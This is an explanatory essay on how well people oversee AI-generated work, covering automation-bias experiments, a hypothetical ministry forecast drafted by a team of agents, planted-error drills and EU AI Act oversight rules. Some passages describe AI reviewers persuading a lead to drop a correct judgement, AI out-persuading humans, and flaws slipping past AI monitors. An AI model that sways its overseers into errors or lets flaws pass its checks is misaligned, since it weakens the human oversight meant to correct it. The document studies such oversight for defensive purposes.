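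Justified trust and automation bias both lead a person to accept a machine's output, but trust is justified only when the machine's record supports it. A lead who accepts a train timetable without checking it, for example, is not biased. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion. In an aircraft experiment described below, researchers measured both and found far more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

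### Aircraft and job applications

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest early experiment on national security decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

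People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often after AI advice, about 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, the measure counted switches from wrong to right answers the same as switches from right to wrong, so it shows how much each group relied on AI, but only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

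A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguished between following good AI advice and following bad. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with the researchers' statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%.

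This is only weak evidence that training helps. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and were not randomly assigned to military training. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they had read that the adviser was well tested, which is how justified trust should work.

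Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials used to calculate it roughly matches all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then seem to be counted as rejecting correct advice. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

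The other early study that people often cite is about recruiters. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model of why better machines might lead to worse decisions. A person can follow the machine for free or pay a cost *C* to find the right answer for certain. If a right decision is worth 1, checking pays only when

*P(machine is wrong) > C*

Let *C* be 0.1. If the machine is wrong 15% of the time, the person checks every case and makes no mistakes. If an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate to 5%, the person stops checking and makes mistakes 5% of the time. That is sensible for someone who bears both the effort of checking and the harm from errors. In the border case, though, the lead bears the effort while the minister bears most of the harm, so the lead will stop checking sooner than the minister would like.

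To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, and they knew which one they had.

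Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and scored better on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. However, the groups barely differed in how often their decisions were right. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the accuracy results as 72.3% for recruiters without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one.

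Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson to Dell'Acqua's, that recruiters with the stronger system should have relied on it more. They would have scored 85% by copying it, but got 74% because they kept overruling it. He also doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate, since the statistical evidence was weak and the instructions differed in several words besides the accuracy figure. The time results look more reliable and suggest that people put in less effort when they think the machine is good, but the study is poor evidence that this made their decisions worse.

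### Checking AI text that contains errors

The task in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) was closer to checking a written assessment than the tasks involving aircraft silhouettes or job applications. In the study, 162 participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation from what participants understood to be a different AI that had checked the answer.

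| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If *b* is the share of wrong answers that a group accepts, then

*acceptance − accuracy = 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b)*

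For the group with AI explanations, the left side is 0.057, so *b* is about 0.6 and the group caught about 40% of the errors.

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but they masked a large effect. People who saw the AI explanations accepted nearly every correct answer, which made up for most of the errors they missed. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the explanations save time without making the check less accurate. For a lead, accepting a wrong claim is worse than rejecting a correct one, because the wrong claim goes into a signed report, while rejecting a correct one wastes a few minutes.

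Participants did not trust the explanations more than other groups trusted the article or the passages, but their trust in the AI that had written the answers rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. If a ministry added a reviewer, its leads could likewise become more confident in the drafting model without feeling that they had trusted the review much.

The experiment put the AI checker at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers had instructed it to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. People in that group also could not open the article, so they had no other source to consult. A border lead can open the press reports, but 25 seconds is close to the 30 that the lead has for each claim. A lead who spends that time reading the reviewer's comment is in much the same position as these participants.

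*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at Google DeepMind. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models, with ten different forms of AI help. They relied too much on help that included the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, but not on help that included only search results and quoted evidence. As people got better at the task, the evidence alone stopped helping and the forms that included a verdict did harm. A ministry that tests its review screen on new staff might therefore get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

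The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when the correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Many review screens make correction extra work, since accepting a claim takes one click and rejecting it means writing a better one.

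### Professionals

Most of the people in these studies had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this explains much of the bias. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though one of the nine is listed twice. Many of the findings of bias came from online workers who knew nothing about the task and earned more by hurrying. When professionals did tasks close to their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

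A weaker automation bias can still cause errors, as a study of pathology shows. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers looked at whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. As in the cadet study, the rate must be higher among cases where the AI gave wrong advice that contradicted the expert.

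Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, which is surprising because people often blame haste for automation bias. When a reversal did happen, time pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate. Neither result is firm, because the researchers had to discard some data and could report only descriptive figures.

Randomised trials suggest that doctors can be misled by bad AI advice and can also fail to benefit from good advice. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that showing them a visual explanation of the AI's output did not remove the effect. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 produced no statistically significant improvement in doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. GPT-4 did well by itself, so the doctors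 apparently did not make much use of its advice. A second trial by the same group found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients but made the doctors slower.

The evidence therefore suggests that even a conscientious expert will sometimes abandon a correct judgement, and will be worse at finding errors when a machine has already reported none. An experienced lead is still unlikely to approve everything.

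### What a team of agents adds

None of these experiments had a person approve a report written by a team of agents. Some claims about how such a team affects its human lead are therefore inferences, even where the mechanism is familiar.

The effect of a "reviewed" label has the best support, because the explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues worked much like such a label. But a manuscript can be accurately labelled "reviewed" even if the review missed most of its errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the contents. Both models are old, and current ones should do better.

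These experiments did not measure how far agreement among agents sways a lead. A lead who sees the gatherer, the drafting model and the reviewer all accept a claim may well feel that three parties have confirmed it, though agents that share their errors confirm very little. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, fears this effect at the level of governments. Brenner expects rival AI systems to disagree, and argues that if they ever reached a consensus inside a government, surprise would become more likely. This is opinion, but the intelligence failures over Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 2002 were both failures of consensus.

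Agents also argue well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is more impressive because someone who only wants to end a conversation can say they agree, but is less likely to give money.

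The finding about donors may not apply to analysts, who have sources to consult and a professional duty to question claims. If it does, the adversarial reviewer is a risk as well as a safeguard. Suppose the lead has added a 15% chance of a strike, which brings the forecast for the border to 32%. The reviewer objects, in three confident paragraphs, that the union has not struck in a decade and that 15% is alarmist. The lead cuts the figure to 5%, and the forecast falls to 24%. A procedure meant to prevent errors has led the lead to make an error of commission. The pathologists' 38 reversals show that experts do give up correct judgements after wrong advice, and *AI Consilium* cites evidence that explanations written by language models can affect whether clinicians accept a recommendation. The idea that better-argued objections produce more such reversals among analysts is plausible but still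 a guess.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises the related concern that a wrong judgement in a chain of agents may lead to further errors, because later agents act on it and plan around it. By the time the lead sees the border draft, the claim that three sources agree may have shaped the estimate for political risk, the wording of the main judgement and the reviewer's summary. The lead would then see the same mistake in several places and might take it for corroboration. The paper argues that this danger exists but does not measure it.

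Volume probably does more harm than any of these, because it creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. The lead has to divide their attention among 60 claims, most of them correct, and has other reports to sign. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study saw a wrong answer about once in every three or four. If only three of the 60 border claims are wrong, the lead may read 20 correct ones before reaching a wrong one, and could easily be less alert by then than those participants were.

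Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, worries about what this does to analysts over years. He describes the pressures as structural, meaning that nobody has to intend them. Leads at the ministry could stop reading closely without any manager telling them to, because the system counts finished reports but not opened sources, which makes the fast leads look best. He wants analysts to choose their posture explicitly. In the border case, that might mean deciding before opening the draft whether to read it quickly or scrutinize it. His essay argues its case without measurements, and the pathology study gives it only partial support, since time pressure there did not make reversals more frequent, though an hour-long experiment could not detect a change in habits that takes years.

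### Three wrong claims out of 60

A small change in the lead's attention can have a large effect on the signed report. Suppose three of the border report's 60 claims are wrong and the lead has a 70% chance of catching each one. On average, 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 wrong claims get through, and the chance of catching all three is 0.7³, or 34%.

Now suppose the software marks every claim "verified" and this halves the lead's chance of catching each error, from 0.7 to 0.35. The lead then misses an average of 1.95 of the three wrong claims, and the chance of catching all three falls to 4%. These figures are invented, but the drop from 0.7 to 0.35 is about as large as the one in Irons and colleagues' experiment, from roughly 74% to 40%.

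The averages don't depend on whether the lead's misses are related, but the 34% and 4% assume that the lead catches or misses each error independently. If the lead were either alert for the whole half hour or not alert for any of it, the chance of catching all three errors would be 70% without the label and 35% with it. Real leads presumably fall between these two cases.

This comparison is unfair to the reviewer, which may have removed some errors before the lead saw the draft. The table adds that possibility:

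| Review before the lead reads | Wrong claims that reach the lead | Lead's catch rate | Wrong claims in the signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no label | 3 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Label only, no errors caught | 3 | 0.35 | 1.95 |
| Catches 22% of errors | 2.33 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| Catches 54% | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Catches 80% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

A reviewer's label makes the lead less attentive, so the reviewer has to catch about 54% of the errors just to compensate. One that catches 22%, the better of the two rates in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, would leave the signed report worse than having no reviewer. One that catches 80% would more than halve the number of errors, even with a lead who is half as attentive. This is therefore an argument against weak reviewers with reassuring labels. Even the estimate for the 80% reviewer may be optimistic, because the errors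 that survive a good review are likely to be subtle, and the lead might catch fewer than 35% of those.

The calculation covers only errors that appear in the report. The missing labour branch is not one of the 60 claims, so a lead who caught every one of those errors would still have signed a forecast that ignored strikes.

### When the lead is right to defer

Collins's reading of the recruiter study and much of the recent evidence count against having leads overrule machines more often. In the data from Jain and colleagues, the AI judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, while people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. If the machine is better than the lead, a lead who insists on independent judgement will make the report worse.

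Professional forecasters no longer have a clear lead over AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points a year before the spring round. A team lead who assumes that an experienced human must be the better judge of whether a border will close is relying on outdated evidence.

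The tie does not show that leads should accept what their agents produce. The bots were the ten best available, and a ministry's drafting model may be very different. The comparison was also between people and bots, so it did not test whether a forecaster working with a bot does better than either alone.

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. Teams were more likely to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, or when the AI did part of the task and left the rest to people. The medical trials fit this pattern. Doctors with AI often did better than doctors without it, but neither a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues nor the earlier trial on managing patients showed that they automatically did better than the AI alone.

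A lead who overrules a good machine is usually wrong. Suppose the machine is right about 90% of claims and the lead about 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree about 26 claims in every 100, and the machine is right about 18 of those and the lead about 8. Always overruling the machine therefore gives 80% accuracy, compared with 90% for never overruling it. To beat 90%, the lead has to be able to tell which disagreements are among the 8 where the lead is right.

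Jain and colleagues used the AI's own confidence to choose which sentences people should decide. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people search results and evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised it to 91.3%. The gains are modest, but this is one of the few cases in which people improved the results of an AI that was more accurate than they were overall. The gains depended on the AI being less confident when it was more likely to be wrong, which a ministry would have to check for its own system.

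Specific knowledge can also help a lead tell when to disagree with the machine. If the lead has opened two press reports and seen that they share a text, the machine's better average doesn't matter, because the lead has seen something it evidently missed. A lead who knows that customs officers are angry about their pay has a similar advantage. Brenner gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. CIA analysts who lacked recent photographs concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, because it had never done anything like that before. He thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. But the CIA analysts were human, so a human check doesn't protect against this mistake without specific evidence such as the photographs.

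When the lead has neither a source nor special knowledge, deferring to the system may well be the most accurate policy, but it changes what the lead can tell the minister. If the system has matched professional forecasters on 200 similar questions, the lead can cite that record as a respectable reason for having signed. The lead can then explain why they trusted the forecast, but not why it was 20%. A lead who deferred without knowing of any such record cannot give that reason, even if the system later proves accurate.

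## What a human lead's approval should rest on

A lead who defers to an AI system with a good track record signs the report in the same way as a lead who opens every source. The minister cannot tell from the signature which kind of lead signed, and may assume more checking than either had time to do. A ministry can reduce this confusion by deciding what a signature means and keeping a record that supports it.

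### Four meanings of a signature

A lead who signs might be certifying any of four things, and each needs a different record:

| What the lead certifies | Record that would support it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the report" | The exact version, when the lead opened it, and any questions or changes | Whether the report is right |
| "I checked its evidence" | Which claims the lead checked, how the lead chose them, the passages opened and the results | The claims nobody checked |
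| "I agree with the judgement" | The lead's own estimate from before reading the draft, and the reasons for any change | Whether the lead judges such things well |
| "I accept responsibility for the process" | Who chose the agents and set the deadline, which checks ran, and their known error rates | Whether this particular forecast is sound |

A lead can honestly certify one of these without the others. A head of department might accept responsibility for a process even if its latest forecast seems too low. An expert on customs unions might agree with a forecast after reading only its first line. In the border case, the lead had probably read the report, but the minister assumed the signature also covered the evidence.

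Instead of only signing, the lead could write a short note: "I read this in full. I checked claims 4, 11, 12 and 30 because the forecast depends on them, and 22 and 51 at random. Claims 11 and 12 share a source. My estimate was 35% before reading and is now 30%. I relied on software for the arithmetic." The note takes a couple of minutes to write and gives the minister something to ask about, such as why the lead came down from 35%.

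Such notes become more useful when the ministry compares them with errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects were found. If reports that leads had "checked" contained as many errors as those they had only "read", the ministry would know that the checks were achieving little.

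### What 30 minutes can cover

To check a claim properly, the lead has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the draft. If this takes four minutes, 30 minutes is enough for seven of the 60 claims. Suppose that three of the 60 are wrong, and that the lead picks seven at random and recognises any wrong claim among them. The chance that all seven are sound is

*(53 × 52 × 51) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.685*

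because all three wrong claims have to be among the 53 that the lead did not pick. The lead therefore finds at least one of them only 31.5% of the time. For a 95% chance, the lead would have to check 38 claims, which would take more than two and a half hours.

A sample with no errors is also weak evidence that the rest of the report is sound. Even if 19 of the 60 claims were wrong, a random sample of seven would contain only correct claims about 6% of the time.

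The lead could instead check the claims on which the forecast depends. Suppose there are seven, including the false claim that three sources independently report the officials' promise. Checking all seven would always cover that claim, whereas a random sample of seven claims would include it only 12% of the time. The lead might miss the other two errors, but they would not change the forecast.

If the promise was worthless and the chance of a political dispute was 12% instead of 7%, the forecast would rise from 20% to 24%. Adding strikes to the sub-questions, at 15%, would raise it from 20% to 32%. The lead's first few minutes are therefore better spent on the list of sub-questions than on any of the 60 claims.

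The lead could even do this before the agents start searching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. A lead who had to approve the decomposer's list could have added labour disputes before the other agents built on the omission.

Random checks are still useful because nobody can predict which claims they will cover and because they give the ministry a fair estimate of its error rate. Checking two random claims from each of 50 reports gives a sample of 100. If five are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. A lead with half an hour might spend five minutes on the sub-questions, 16 minutes on the four most important claims and eight minutes on two claims that software picks at random.

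### Making the lead think first

Even a well-chosen check can fail if it would give the same result whether the claim was right or wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants were often very confident even when they missed these defects, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. A lead who clicks a link and sees an article about the right crossing is making a generic check. Comparing the texts of two press reports is a better check because it would show whether they were copies.

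One remedy is to have the lead write down an estimate before seeing the draft. This is cognitive forcing, in which software interrupts automatic acceptance of a machine's answer by withholding it or requiring some thought first. According to the research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

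The method suits the border case because it might also expose an omission. A lead who starts from the draft sees only the three causes it mentions. Spending five minutes beforehand listing ways a crossing could close might bring strikes to mind. The lead's own estimate would be rough, and the lead need not prefer it to the machine's. It is useful mainly for showing how far the draft changed the lead's mind.

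The evidence is weaker for prompts that make people reflect after they have seen the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth saw no prompts.

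People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who saw no prompts. One statistical model linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a ministry should not choose its prompts by asking leads which they like.

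Forced pauses may help if they come when the lead's trust in the AI is high. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025) studied members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance on the AI. Giving people reasons against the AI's answer when their trust was high, and reasons for it when their trust was low, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. To use either method, a ministry would need a way to tell how much the lead trusts the system at a given moment.

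### Making the evidence easy to see

People check more when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out. A border report could show the source passage beside each claim, which might cut the four minutes of checking to one.

An older experiment suggests why this could work. For *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 70 students a scenario in which a flight computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and saw both equally clearly. On average they did not favour the computer, and they usually followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad automated advice in a simulator mostly do so because they fail to look at the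 other instruments, rather than because they look at them and discount them.

Showing the agents' steps is less clearly helpful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which the steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. For instance, a sensible-looking search history might reassure a lead who has not read any of the results. The paper's redesigned display reduced the time people spent finding errors, so how a ministry presents its audit trail may matter as much as what the trail contains.

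### Planting errors

A ministry can measure how carefully its leads read by planting errors in drafts. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An investigator picks a mistake that matters but is not obvious, inserts it into the AI's output and sees whether the user rejects it. Afterwards the investigator corrects any harm, explains the drill and, if necessary, offers training.

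The paper proposes drills but does not test them, so it does not show that they make people more careful. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They would allow drills for nuclear command and control only in a separate training environment. In a ministry, the software would have to remove each planted claim before the report reached the minister.

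*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the whole chain of checks, including cases where the monitors never pass a flaw on to a person. A ministry could plant errors before the adversarial reviewer sees the draft and count how many reach the signed version.

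Suppose the ministry plants one wrong claim in each of 40 drafts after the AI review, and the lead catches 28, or 70%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82%. If the lead also found 14 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 in total, so about six went out under the lead's signature.

That estimate assumes real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may be harder, just as natural errors in agents' logs lack some of the clues that inserted ones leave. The ministry should also plant omissions, for example by deleting a sub-question from the decomposer's list, because a lead who is good at catching false claims may still overlook a missing sub-question.

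*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) also proposes using planted errors to test an AI's judgement in scientific work. A person works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known fault. They compare how the AI does with neutral instructions and with explicit instructions to audit. They then recalculate figures from the inputs, trace any disagreement to quoted evidence, and record the time and access conditions. This method is too slow for every border report, but a ministry could use it to test its adversarial reviewer a few times a year.

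### Workload and a second reader

The evidence for limiting a lead's workload is indirect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed a human to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to a report with 60 claims and each review took four minutes, the lead would need about 94 minutes for the first system and 71 for the second. A ministry that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this difference.

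*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study with tutors, treats poor work design as a way oversight can fail, as well as a burden on the people who do it. For a lead with half an hour per report, the simplest improvement might be a shorter report. Agents can add claims with almost no effort, but the lead needs four minutes to check each one, so a report with 15 claims would take an hour to check completely.

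A ministry should also not treat a refusal to sign as a failure. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tests human approval of AI-assisted social science, counted it as a success when the person in charge blocked a study because of a design flaw. An office that counts only finished reports encourages its leads to sign despite such flaws. An office that credits refusals would still have to review them, since a lead could avoid approving any errors by rejecting everything.

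Adding a second person may help less than expected. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, either alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that was usually right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. People missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help either.

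Training people about the two kinds of error did help, though only with wrong instructions:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. None of the measures reduced the number of missed events, which are the closest equivalent to the missing labour branch. These results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training cannot prevent automation bias, but they show that specific training can reduce part of it.

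The co-pilots in the experiment were students who also had multiplication problems to solve, so a dedicated second reader might do better. A second reader also adds more coverage by checking different claims from the first. If two people each check a different random seven claims, their chance of covering at least one of three wrong ones is 56%, compared with 31.5% if they both check the same seven.

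### Whether accountability makes people check

A lead who has to answer for a forecast may read it more carefully. The best-known evidence for this is *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). In its flight simulation, people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

Later evidence is mixed. Shah and Bliss reported a supporting result in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In their study, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

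Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found no such benefit from accountability. They had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose job applicants using a dashboard that misjudged three of the ten candidates for each post. Participants could see the errors only if they clicked past the overview. One group read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not check more. A group that read a warning about possible errors in the system did check more, and people who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

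*Automation Bias*, an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also gives reason for caution. It tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the study had made them accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. A sense of accountability might make people careful, or careful pilots might simply feel accountable.

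In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) reviewed the research and found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. He noted that an authority figure had been present in earlier experiments and that nobody knew how long the effects lasted. His own test with 40 people was inconclusive. The border lead reads alone, perhaps hundreds of times a year, so any effect may well be weaker than in a laboratory.

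Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. A ministry could therefore tell its leads in advance that someone outside the team will pick signed reports at random and ask the leads how they checked them. That seems more promising than having leads sign a statement saying "I accept responsibility", which resembles the instruction that failed in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. If leads lacked time to check the reports, the statement would also make them moral crumple zones, blamed for errors they had little chance to catch.

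### What the rules would require

The article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* that warned of an illusion of understanding goes on to make five recommendations for intelligence agencies:

- Separate AI contributions from human ones in each product, and describe the prompts behind them.
- Enforce the use of dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques, so that human thinking stays central.
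- Use several AI models together with human judgement, to avoid everyone reaching the same answer.
- Train analysts in the limits of AI, such as invented facts and overconfidence.
- Create audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases in which AI led to a mistaken judgement.

The first and last of these would give an inquiry much of what it needs. How well the other three work depends on how an agency carries them out. Several models may share the same errors, devil's advocacy can become a ritual, and the flight experiment suggests that training works better when it covers the specific errors people make. None of the five sets a minimum time for the human check or requires anyone to measure how well it works.

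An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the tradecraft standards should cover the data given to an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It proposes building these requirements into the software so that analysts don't have to remember them. Recording the reason for choosing a model is useful because the choice is a human decision that someone can defend. If a manager had picked the border team's evidence gatherer for its speed, the record would show it. The piece also warns that tradecraft can become "performative", and more fields to fill in could make that worse.

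The European Union's AI Act is binding law, with several articles on logs and oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically.
- Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
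- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect in July 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these include all four articles on the list.

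Even then, the Act will not cover most intelligence analysis. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. A civilian ministry might also fall outside the high-risk rules, because the border categories mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk posed by a traveller, rather than forecasts about a crossing. A bank's forecast of a country's default is probably not high-risk either, although its system for scoring people's creditworthiness is.

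A ministry could still reasonably choose the Act as a model. Article 26 goes further than ICD 505 because it requires that the person overseeing the system have competence and support as well as authority. But Article 14 requires only a design that makes oversight possible, and does not require anyone to find out how many errors the overseers catch. Hunter and colleagues suggest that Article 14's reference to over-reliance could give organisations a legal reason to run drills.

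### When oversight protects a bad system

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), based on 41 such policies, that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security, and that they let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm these systems cause.

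In the border case, a critic might have objected that nobody knew how often the decomposer missed an important cause. The ministry could have replied that a person approved every report. That reply would have ended the discussion without addressing the objection, and after the strike it would have put the blame on the lead.

Supporters of human oversight can answer that Green's criticism applies to nominal checks, where a rule merely requires a person to approve the output, and not to tested ones. If the ministry has planted 200 errors and its leads caught 170 under normal deadlines, it has evidence that the check removes many errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on law, psychology and computer science, likewise holds that effective oversight needs some way to evaluate whether it works.

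This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes much of Green's case. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, submit that evidence to public review, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. Few of the rules on human approval require this. Public review would also be difficult for an intelligence agency, though a parliamentary committee or an inspector general could review the evidence in secret.

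Green also argues that even effective oversight could legitimise an unjust system, and testing does not address that problem. If the ministry used its forecasts to break strikes before they began, a lead who caught every error would only make the forecasts more useful for that purpose. Whether the ministry should have such a system is a separate decision that the lead's approval cannot settle.

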